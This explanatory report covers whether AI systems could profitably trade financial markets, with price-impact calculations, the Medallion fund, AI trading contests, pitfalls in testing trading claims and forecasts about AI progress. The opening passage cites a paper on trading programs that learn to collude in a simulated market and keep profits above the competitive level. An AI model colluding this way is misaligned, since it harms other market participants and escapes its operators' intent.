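Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the Wharton paper uses the word "collusion" even though it rules out any agreement, communication or intent. His complaint about the word is fair, but the simulated profits are still above the competitive level. A more serious limitation is that the simulated market is much simpler than a real one. The Wharton paper shows that programs can learn to collude, but not whether any trading firm's programs have done so.

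### How a trader's own orders limit profit

Somebody who wants to buy $60 million of a stock normally splits the order into small pieces and buys them over minutes, hours or days. The purchases still push the price up. On average, the rise roughly follows a square-root rule:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Volatility here is the typical size of a day's price move. If volatility is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. An order four times as large moves it by about 0.4%, only twice as much.

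*The "double" square-root law* (2025), a study of data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, calls the rule one of the most robust regularities researchers have found in 30 years. According to *Co-impact* (2018), it holds across products, markets, periods and trading strategies. Researchers have proposed many explanations, but *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports that they haven't agreed on one.

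The buyer pays less than the final impact on most of the order, because the price rises as they buy. *The two square root laws of market impact* (2023) explains that impact also grows with the square root of the amount bought so far. The first quarter of the order therefore causes half of the price rise. The average cost over the whole order is two-thirds of the final impact.

#### Finding the best order size

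Take a stock with $1 billion of daily trading volume and 2% daily volatility. A trader has a forecast edge of 0.5%, meaning that the price will rise by 0.5% more on average than the market expects. The profit is:

profit = order size × (edge − ⅔ × volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume))

| Order | Final price impact | Average cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $37,000 |
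| $62.5 million | 0.50% | 0.33% | $104,000 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | 0.42% | $78,000 |
| $140.6 million | 0.75% | 0.50% | $0 |
| $200 million | 0.89% | 0.60% | −$193,000 |

The best order is $62.5 million. At that size the final impact equals the edge, and any further buying costs more than it is expected to earn. In general:

best order = daily volume × (edge ÷ volatility)²

Here that is $1 billion × (0.5 ÷ 2)², or $62.5 million. The average cost is 0.33%, which leaves 0.17% of the 0.5% edge, or about $104,000 on $62.5 million.

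If the edge doubles to 1%, the most profitable order is four times as large, at $250 million, and each dollar earns twice as much, so the profit is eight times as large, at about $833,000. Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so a slightly better forecaster can make much more money than its rivals.

These figures ignore the cost of closing the position. Selling pushes the price down, so the real profit would be smaller. The second result is also less reliable than the first. *Co-impact* finds that the rule works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. The $62.5 million order is 6.25% of the volume, but the $250 million order is 25%.

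A trader who found a new 0.5% edge in 100 such stocks on each of 250 trading days would make about $2.6 billion a year. This would require 25,000 good forecasts, each about something the rest of the market had missed.

### Rivals, fading patterns and luck

The calculation assumes that only one trader has the forecast. If several identical systems have it, their orders push up the price together. *Co-impact* found that when traders crowd into the same position, the square-root rule applies to their combined order. The next table uses the same stock and 0.5% edge, and assumes that each system chooses its best order given what the others do.

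| Identical systems | Combined order | Combined profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $62.5 million | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| 2 | $90 million | $90,000 | $45,000 |
| 5 | $116 million | $53,000 | $11,000 |
| 10 | $128 million | $30,000 | $3,000 |

Ten superhuman traders would together earn less than a third of what one would earn alone. If just three of them each traded the full $62.5 million without allowing for the others, all three would lose money. A market could therefore be full of excellent AI traders without any of them earning an impressive return. An assessor who looked only at profits would underestimate them.

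A pattern also fades as people trade on it. Suppose a stock tends to rise on Monday mornings. Traders who notice will buy on Friday afternoon, which moves some of the rise to Friday. Others notice that and buy on Friday morning. Eventually the Monday rise disappears, but a system trained on the old data will keep buying in expectation of it.

Good strategies can also fail suddenly. Jane Street, a trading firm with 3,500 employees, lost about $15 billion in July 2026, as Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month* reports. The firm had invested in Situational Awareness and held Asian stocks that fell. According to an internal memo reported by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), much of the loss came from the same trades that had done very well in the previous quarter.

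Some events can't be predicted with certainty from the available data. Before a clinical trial ends, an AI might correctly estimate that a drug has a 60% chance of success when the share price implies 50%. The drug would still have a 40% chance of failing, and more analysis wouldn't remove that uncertainty because the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet.

The same applies to the stock in the example. If daily moves are normally distributed, a 0.5% edge means the price goes the right way on about 60% of days. A typical day's move changes the value of the $62.5 million position by $1.25 million, or 12 times the expected profit. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) likewise finds that ordinary uncertainty in prices is much larger than the average impact of an order, so the trader can't easily tell from one trade whether its estimate of the cost was right.

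Borrowing magnifies losses from bad luck, which may force a fund to sell before it finds out whether its forecast was right. News Anyway cites reports that Situational Awareness's leverage reached 400%. If that means $4 of investments for every $1 of its own money, a fall of about 17% in those investments would wipe out 67% of the fund's own money.

### The Medallion fund

The best human benchmark is the hedge fund company Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. The mathematician Jim Simons founded the company and employed dozens of people with doctorates. They used computers heavily, so Medallion is a standard for what a very good institution can do with ordinary software.

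The Medallion Fund's returns averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. After fees, the average was 39.2%, according to Voronoi's *Jim Simons' Medallion Fund vs. S&P 500 Returns*, and Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* counts one down year. All these figures come from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Simons, because the fund is secretive.

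Finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion at the start would have grown to $398.7 million before fees. LeCompte, who summarises Cornell's paper, gives a compound return of 63.3% a year. Perfectly timing the stock market would have earned 39.8% a year. Medallion could beat that because it held thousands of short-term positions, some betting on rises and others on falls, rather than making one decision about the whole market.

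Nobody could have turned $100 into $398.7 million this way. *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* (Guo and Liu, 2024) argues that the yearly returns should not be compounded, and proposes an estimate based on the fund's size and trading profits. Compounding assumes that every dollar of profit went back into the fund and earned the same return. But Medallion closed to outside investors, in 1993 or 2003 depending on the account, and appears to pay out large sums each year to stay at a constant size, according to The 7 Circles' blog post *Renaissance*.

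A fund that earned 66% a year on $10 billion and paid out the profit every year would have distributed about $205 billion after 31 years and would still hold $10 billion. If it could have reinvested all its profit at 63.3% a year, it would have ended with about $40 quadrillion, far more than everything in the world is worth.

Price impact explains why such a fund has to stay small. In the stock example, a trader placing the most profitable order would earn nothing if it made the order 2.25 times as large. Renaissance's other funds have had more ordinary results. News Anyway reports that Renaissance's Institutional Equities fund was down over the first six months of 2026 and up 4.5% over the first seven. Seven months is a short period and the funds trade differently, but the firm evidently can't apply Medallion's methods to unlimited amounts of money.

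An AI that earned 70% on $1 million would not have matched Medallion, because orders that small hardly move prices. To match it, the AI would have to earn such returns on billions of dollars for decades.

### How much a superior trader could earn

Published profits give a rough idea of the money available, but the largest figure, hedge funds' total gains, is misleading because most of it was an ordinary return on a very large amount of money in a good year. Hedge funds made $543 billion for their investors in 2025 according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*, or $527 billion according to HFR's *Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital Surges Past Historic $5 Trillion Milestone*. The average fund returned 12.6%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned 17.9%, according to Forbes' *Britanski milijader ispisao povijest hedge fondova*. Many hedge funds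 hold much more than shares, so the index isn't a fair benchmark for all of them, but an investor could have earned its return without any skill.

The 20 most successful managers are a better guide. They earned $115.8 billion in 2025, a return of 15.7%, which implies that they managed about $740 billion. They beat the average fund by 3.1 percentage points, worth about $23 billion. Even this may be too high, because the list ranks managers by what they have earned since they started, so it leaves out those who had bad luck. The 20 made 21% of the industry's $543 billion in gains in 2025. Rick Sopher, who compiles the figures, puts their share for that year at 41%, but that is their share of all gains since the funds began.

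The income of trading firms that supply liquidity depends less on a rising market. VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026) gives these firms' net trading revenue for 2025.

| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion |
| Total | $64.1 billion |

Revenue has to cover salaries, computers and interest. In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street made $10.3 billion of profit on $16.1 billion of revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. At that 64% margin, Jane Street would have made about $25 billion of profit in 2025, and the three firms together about $41 billion. Some of this profit came from stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, rather than from trading skill in the usual sense.

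An AI as good as the best trading firm could therefore earn about $25 billion a year. One that replaced all three firms and also captured the top managers' $23 billion advantage could earn about $64 billion. Profits could exceed both figures, because a much better trader could also take money from pension funds and other investors that these firms don't reach, and because 2026 has been more profitable so far. Jane Street's revenue passed $40 billion by the end of July, despite a loss that month. But the investors losing money would eventually notice and could move what they had left into index funds.

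AI companies rarely publish the cost of training their best models, so the comparison below uses three assumed costs.

| Cost of one training run | Time to earn it at $25 billion a year | Time to earn it at $64 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 weeks | 6 days |
| $10 billion | 5 months | 8 weeks |
| $100 billion | 4 years | 19 months |

At the lower costs, trading would easily pay for the next model, which supports the idea that an AI could earn its own computing budget, though it might not do so for long. If training costs grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for hardware spending, the cost of a run would rise from $10 billion to $25 billion after one year and $62.5 billion after two, almost as much as the more successful of these two traders earned in a year.

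## Testing a claim that an AI beats the market

Several AI agents have made money by trading, but there is not yet public evidence that any did so through skill. A good return over a few months is weak evidence of skill, because luck, a rising market or a faulty test can also produce one.

### What AI traders have earned

The largest public record comes from a group that runs two trading platforms. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed 3,505 accounts on the first platform for three weeks in February and March. Users deposited real cryptocurrency and chose settings such as how much risk to take, and a language model then traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. Each swap cost 2.3%, so an agent that bought and sold ten times while prices stood still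 would have lost 37% of its money.

On the second platform, agents bet on the prices of about 100 assets, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August, they made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, while a sample of human traders on the same exchange did so on 50%. The simulation favored the agents because their orders never moved the price. Even without trading fees, the agents would have lost $148,000 between 8 June and 26 July. Most of them ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, but when Barton and colleagues gave 416 of the same situations to leading models from several companies, they found no clear difference in decision quality. The group built both platforms, so it had no reason to exaggerate the losses.

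Alpha Arena, a better-known contest run by the startup Nof1, gives AI models real money and lets them trade without human help, as Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) explains. In the first contest, in autumn 2025, six models received $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Qwen and DeepSeek made money, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half of theirs, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*.

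In a later round, eight models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that together they lost about a third of their capital, and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. In the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 did best with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. Two weeks is far too short to rank the models, and one contest involved heavy borrowing, which magnifies losses.

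Investment firms that use AI report better results, but it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. AQR, the firm where Pedersen works, now uses machine learning to weigh the signals behind its trades, a job its staff used to do. Hyatt reports in *Πώς η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη διπλασίασε τις περιουσίες τριών δισεκατομμυριούχων* that one AQR fund returned 19.6% a year over five years, compared with about 8% for most similar funds. The fund is market-neutral, meaning it balances bets on rising shares with bets on falling ones, so a rising market explains little of its gain. This is decent evidence that AI can help a good firm, but people still design AQR's models, so it is weak evidence of what an AI could do alone.

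Two other claims from 2026 are good practice for the tests below. QuantumStreet AI (2026), which sells AI-driven strategies, announced that one of its share indexes gained 11.50% in the first half of the year, beating a fund that tracks the S&P 500 by 1.99 percentage points. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their system's simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August, when the same kind of index fund gained 14.4%. The account fell further than the index fund at its worst point. The system also had fixed rules as a fallback for its language models, so the models may not have produced all of the gain.

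### Three benchmarks from 2025

Three earlier studies tested older models under more controlled conditions.

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models a simulated $100,000 each to trade shares in 20 large American companies from March to June 2025. Every day the models saw prices, news and company data, then decided which holdings to increase or reduce. An investor who bought equal amounts of all 20 shares and held them would have gained 0.4%. Eight models did better, and five of those gained more than 2%. A version of Qwen3 gained the most, at 2.5%.

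The study left out trading costs. If an agent traded half its portfolio each day at a cost of 0.05% of the amount traded, it would have paid about 2% over the 82 trading days, which is nearly all of the best model's lead. The results also depended on the period. In a separate test, every model did worse than buying and holding in the falling market of January to April but better in the rising market of May to August, with one model moving from last place to first.

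*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The models managed simulated portfolios of 15 American shares, and separate portfolios of bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on future events. All 21 gained between 1.78% and 6.25% on shares, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best result on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket.

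Yu and colleagues also compared these returns with the models' places on LMArena, a general ranking based on which answers people prefer. The correlation was 0.054 for shares, which is practically none, and −0.38 for Polymarket. A model's general ranking therefore didn't help to predict whether it would trade well. The models' timing added little in shares, since delaying every decision by two days hardly changed their average return.

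In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four designs of trading agent with each of five language models in August and September 2025. The best of the 20 combinations gained 40.83% trading Tesla shares, while the shares rose by 46.88%. This does not fit the paper's conclusion that agents consistently beat buying and holding. One design, TradeAgent, lost 38.72% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another lost 29.15% with all five models, which suggests that the choice of model had no effect on its trades.

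### How long a record has to be

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return. Traders usually state it per year. The t-statistic measures how far an average is from zero compared with its uncertainty, and for a trading record it is roughly:

t ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

Suppose a strategy earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate, with a volatility of 10%, so its Sharpe ratio is 1. After one year, the average return is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. After nine years, the uncertainty falls to 10 ÷ √9, or 3.3 points. The average return is then three times its uncertainty, which means the t-statistic is 3. Researchers often accept a t-statistic of 2, but 3 is more sensible in a field where many people test many strategies.

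| True Sharpe ratio | Time to reach t = 2 | Time to reach t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years and 3 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 1 year |

Even these times are optimistic. A strategy's results over nine years may be better or worse than its long-run average, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has only a 50% chance of passing 3 by then.

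AI companies replace their models long before nine years are up, so no single model will have a record that long. A system can shorten the wait by making many independent bets. Buying shares in a hundred chip companies is close to making one bet, though, because the shares tend to move together. The trader from the previous section, whose forecasts have an edge of 0.5% on a stock that moves 2% a day, needs about 144 independent bets to reach t = 3, or about 1,300 if price impact removes two-thirds of the edge.

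Yu and colleagues observed 50 trading days, about a fifth of a trading year. Over that period, a Sharpe ratio of 2 gives a t-statistic of only about 0.9. GPT-4.1 had the highest ratio in shares, 2.64, which gives about 1.2. If 20 traders with no skill bet independently, the best of them would have an expected t-statistic of about 1.9, so luck alone could easily produce a better result than GPT-4.1's. This comparison is a little harsh because the models held many of the same shares, so luck would have spread their results less widely. But a t-statistic of 1.2 would be weak evidence even for a single model chosen in advance.

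QuantumStreet's index does no better. The company limited its deviation from the S&P 500 to about 2.5% a year, or about 1.8% over six months. A lead of 1.99 points therefore gives a t-statistic of about 1.1, and an index built without skill would do at least that well about one time in eight.

A high t-statistic can also be misleading. The best Tesla trader had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 over two months, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.6. Buying and holding Tesla over the same period would have given about 2.4.

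### How a test can mislead

#### Knowing what happened next

A test on past data has look-ahead bias if the system being tested already has information about what happened next. Tests of language models are especially prone to this because the models' training data describes past events. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training ended, its answers were much less accurate and may have been no better than chance.

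Test data can also give a trading strategy information from the future. Wang tried a simple rule that buys a share for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices that were no longer available. With the real publication times, and trades at the next opening, it lost 0.07% per trade. Barton and colleagues had to retract a result because an apparent edge came from faulty timestamps.

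The best way to keep future information out of the test is to run the system live. If that would take too long, the assessor should use only dates after the model's training ended and check the data for leaks. Wang checks for leaks by replacing everything after a chosen day with random prices and headlines, then rerunning the test. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, future data has leaked into the test. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen days were days when the agent made a decision.

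#### Choosing the best of many

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests between AI traders. According to Business Standard, at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. Someone who saw only the winners would think that AI had succeeded in every contest.

Developers can do the same thing in private by trying many versions of a strategy and publishing the best. Bailey and López de Prado's *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014) offers a correction. It first estimates the best Sharpe ratio that luck would produce among *N* independent strategies with no skill:

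expected best ≈ *s* × [0.42 × *Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.58 × *Z*(1 − 1/(2.72 × *N*))]

*s* is the standard deviation of the strategies' Sharpe ratios, and *Z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For 20 strategies, the bracket comes to 1.9. The next step is to calculate how far the published ratio exceeds this expected best, and how likely it is that chance explains the difference.

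Suppose a developer tests 20 strategies on one year of data, so *s* is about 1, and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 2.5. If it were the only strategy tested, we could be over 99% confident that its true ratio was above zero. But the best of 20 would be expected to reach 1.9 by luck alone. Subtracting that leaves 0.6, and the confidence falls to about 73%. If the developer had tried 1,000 strategies, the best would be expected to reach 3.3 by luck, so a ratio of 2.5 would be unimpressive. The full method also accounts for the length of the record and for occasional large losses.

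The correction works only if the developer counts every version and every run, including abandoned versions and repeated runs of the same model. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

#### Ignoring costs

A simulated account often buys at the last quoted price, while a real buyer also pays fees and moves the price. The assessor should ask for a broker's record of real trades. If there isn't one, the simulation should deduct the cost of each trade, including its price impact, as Wang's does.

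The AI itself costs money to run. An agent that uses $20 of computing each trading day has to earn about 50% a year on a $10,000 account to pay for itself. On a $10 million account, the same expense is about 0.05% a year.

#### Hidden risk

A strategy such as selling options might gain 1% in most months but have a 2% chance each month of losing 60%. It loses money on average, yet it has a 62% chance of going two years without a losing month.

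Real agents have the same problem in a milder form. On the second platform that Barton and colleagues studied, agents typically bet five times the money they put behind each position, whether markets were calm or volatile. The exchange forcibly closed 3.2% of the positions because losses had used up the money behind them. These positions accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades.

Different funds can also share a risk without knowing it. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs data on three types of hedge fund. Between the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025, the three types never all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day. This happened three times in 2026, as funds whose portfolios looked very different turned out to be making much the same bet on AI companies.

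An assessor should look at the positions as well as the returns, and calculate what the portfolio would have lost in past crashes. Before the test starts, the trader should state limits on its borrowing and losses.

#### Rising markets

When share prices rise, almost anyone who owns shares makes money. To separate this effect from skill, Wang analyzed 91 runs of six models, covering the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022 and the crash and recovery of 2020. For each run, Wang used a regression to estimate how much of the return came from holding the market as a whole and how much came from favoring small companies, fast-growing companies or shares that had recently done well. The rest is the excess return, which might reflect skill.

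These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant excess return. The agents bought the shares with the best news, but the two models that Wang reran without headlines earned just as much. A simple program that followed price trends made more money than every agent. Wang tested small and medium-sized models, so larger ones might do better.

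The remedy is to subtract what the exposures earned, then compare the agent with a simple rule that takes similar risks. A portfolio would have had to move 2.4 times as much as the market to turn a 14.4% rise into the 34.5% that Jia and colleagues reported, so the market alone probably doesn't explain their result. But their system is built around buying recent winners, so the fair comparison is a program that does the same without language models. In one of their own checks, keeping a constant share of the account in cash gave about the same estimated return as setting that share by the AI's view of the market, which supports making that comparison.

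#### Funds that disappear

Funds that do badly tend to close, and databases often drop them. Suppose 100 funds have no skill, and their returns for the year average zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the worst 30 close and disappear from the record, the other 70 will average a gain of about 5%.

The same bias affects lists of shares. Wang chose 56 companies that are large today. As a group, they gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund, because a list drawn up now leaves out companies that have since shrunk. In a test on 2020, an agent picking at random from that list would, on average, have beaten the fund by a wide margin.

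To avoid this, the assessor should list every fund or agent at the start and keep each one in the average until the end, even if it closes. Successful traders may also go unseen. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. He adds that once such strategies work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on them will pay better than talking about them (both remarks are quoted in Business Standard). Public contests therefore can't rule out that an AI is beating the market in private.

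### Why good forecasters can lose money

AI has done better at forecasting events than at trading. In ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI models predict events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. In its first results, in 2024, experienced human forecasters beat the best models. In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal cups on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time. A live contest is much better evidence than a test on old data, but the winner of any large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilled. The system's average place over several seasons would be better evidence of its skill.

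Company earnings also provide some evidence. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models financial filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result so far. Intelligent Alpha runs a fund based on language models, so it has an interest in the result.

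An AI's forecast that an event has a 70% chance can be correct and still be worth nothing to a trader. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens costs 70 cents, the price already reflects the forecast. If the contract costs 68 cents, the expected profit is two cents, and a two-cent fee would take all of it. Similarly, a company's shares can fall after it reports higher profits because investors had expected even more.

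Disagreeing with the market price is also risky, because the price combines the views of many people and, by now, many programs. An AI that beats every person in a forecasting contest may still be less accurate than the price. If so, most of its large disagreements with the price, which are the cases it bets on, will be its own mistakes.

Forecasting contests also give everyone the same questions, whereas a trader has to find the few worth betting on. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI agents on Polymarket have to search the whole site for opportunities. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed past trading on Kalshi, a similar exchange, and found that an agent that ignores costs can lose money through fees and losing bets. A simple trading rule that allowed for fees did better when prices were volatile.

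### A test that would be convincing

A developer who wants others to believe that its AI beats the market could agree to the following test.

1. Fix the strategy in advance. The developer gives an outside auditor the model version, the instructions, the code and the benchmark it expects to beat. Any later change starts a new record, and the old one stays public.
2. Trade real money. A broker holds the account and reports to the auditor directly. Nobody overrides the AI's decisions if the claim is that it trades alone.
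3. Count every cost. This includes fees, price impact, interest, data and the computing the AI uses.
4. State the risk. The developer sets limits on borrowing and losses, and the test ends in failure if the account breaks them. The auditor also checks what the portfolio would lose in a crash.
5. Wait for enough evidence. The excess return should reach a t of at least 3 after the auditor subtracts what market exposure earned. A system with a true Sharpe ratio of 3 would take about a year, while one with a ratio of 1 might be skilled and still fail after five. If the developer enters 20 systems, the auditor should deflate the best result accordingly.
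6. Increase the capital. The account could start at $1 million and grow tenfold each time the system passes, until additional money earns nothing extra.

The last step determines which claim the record supports. Success with $1 million would show that the AI can beat the market, but not that it can match the Medallion fund.

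## Judging how near these capabilities are

Forecasts, measured trends and market prices are all guides to how near a capability is, but any of them can mislead. Before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, for example, many people had put a date or a probability on a proof, and most expected it much later.

### What forecasters expected before the Riemann proof

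Understanding AI reports that superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that another of the Clay institute's Millennium Prize problems would be solved by the end of the year. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in earlier prediction contests.

Such numbers depend heavily on what "solved" means. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he answered an earlier question about whether AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to. The question counted a problem as solved only once Clay recognised the solution, which it does at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a probability of 2% by 2027, rising to 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and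 superforecasters. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced proofs of two problems on the list, but Clay can't recognise either before late 2028. Mayland's 2% will probably prove an excellent forecast, but it is almost no guide to what AI could do in 2027.

The 2035 date comes from Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, published the site's forecast from just before the announcement and noted that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He also warned that many users don't update their predictions. If 70 people entered 2045 two years ago and never came back, while 30 active users now say 2030, the simple median is still 2045. Zvi thinks the forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

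Three sources report Terence Tao's 2050 forecast differently. Zvi quotes him as saying, 35 days before the announcement, that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Tao thought people and AI might solve it by 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports him saying that nobody should expect a solution before 2050, and that it would take a new kind of AI and new mathematics. "By 2050" and "not before 2050" are very different forecasts. The direct quotation is the safest to rely on, and it sounds more like a guess than a calculation.

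Tao had been much closer on a related question. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he predicted that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and might solve a few high-profile ones. He did not expect it to reach the hardest problem so soon.

Some published forecasts come from very few people. In January 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had 14 forecasters and a median of December 2033 for an AI solving a Millennium problem without help. By July, the question had 16 forecasters and the median had moved to July 2036. A couple of new users could have caused that shift of two and a half years, even without any news about AI.

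Some forecasters expected faster progress. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, a larger group of 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%, though the question did not require AI to do the work. On another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 people put the chance at 38% in late 2025. According to Zvi, Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt by betting in December 2024, at even odds, that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026.

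People inside AI companies sometimes know more than outsiders about how near a capability is. Mayland's forecast depended most on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. About 20 months later a different company, OpenAI, announced its Navier–Stokes proof, so Hassabis's timing was nearly right. Mayland also had to consider whether the remark was hype, since executives gain from optimistic forecasts.

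Specialists were no better than the public at predicting this result. In Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the Riemann hypothesis, says he "really did not see this coming at all". In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says he never expected to see even the weaker quasi-Riemann result in his lifetime, and calls the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking.

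### How much one surprise should change a forecast

An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong. An assessor can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the surprise should shift their opinion.

Suppose an event happens that was forecast to have a 10% chance. Beforehand, an assessor was 70% confident that forecasts of this kind are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and 30% confident that they underestimate the pace of progress and the event's true chance was 60%.

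- Calibrated forecasts and the event: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- Slow forecasts and the event: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- Probability that the forecasts run slow: 0.18 ÷ (0.07 + 0.18) = 72%

If the same group now gives another famous problem a 10% chance, the assessor should estimate 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10%, or about 46%.

The 72% depends on the assumed probabilities. If slow forecasts meant a true chance of 30% instead of 60%, the answer would be 56%. It would also fall if the assessor counted forgotten forecasts about breakthroughs that didn't happen. Suppose the group had also given a second breakthrough a 10% chance, and it didn't happen. That outcome has a 90% chance if the forecasts are calibrated and a 40% chance if they are slow, so the probability that they are slow drops from 72% to 53%. An assessor who updates only on surprises that made the news will be too confident that capabilities are arriving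 earlier than forecast.

Some evidence supports starting at 70%. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and AI could be one of them. Asking experts instead may not help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

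The 72% applies to forecasts about AI and famous mathematical problems. Forecasts about patents and markets may have different errors. If an assessor thinks there is a 25% chance that one shared bias affects all these forecasts, and otherwise keeps the original 30% for trading, the probability that trading forecasts run slow rises modestly to about 40% (0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 30%).

The errors may also differ, since forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about how long its effects will take. Mayland forecast that self-driving taxis would make up 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, well below the expert median of 7.3%, because he gave more weight to regulation and physical obstacles. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. A proof is usable as soon as a computer has checked it, while a new drug still has to go through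 trials and a trader still has to find people to trade with.

Prediction markets can also overreact. Within a week of the Riemann proof, one market's probability that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Zvi thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. He particularly doubted the market's 16% probability of a verified solution within 37 days.

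### Whether success in mathematics carries over

In posts that Zvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the proof is a warning because the methods behind it should extend well beyond mathematics to "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Nobody could make a bomb from that uranium yet, but the same production line might soon produce material that could be used in one.

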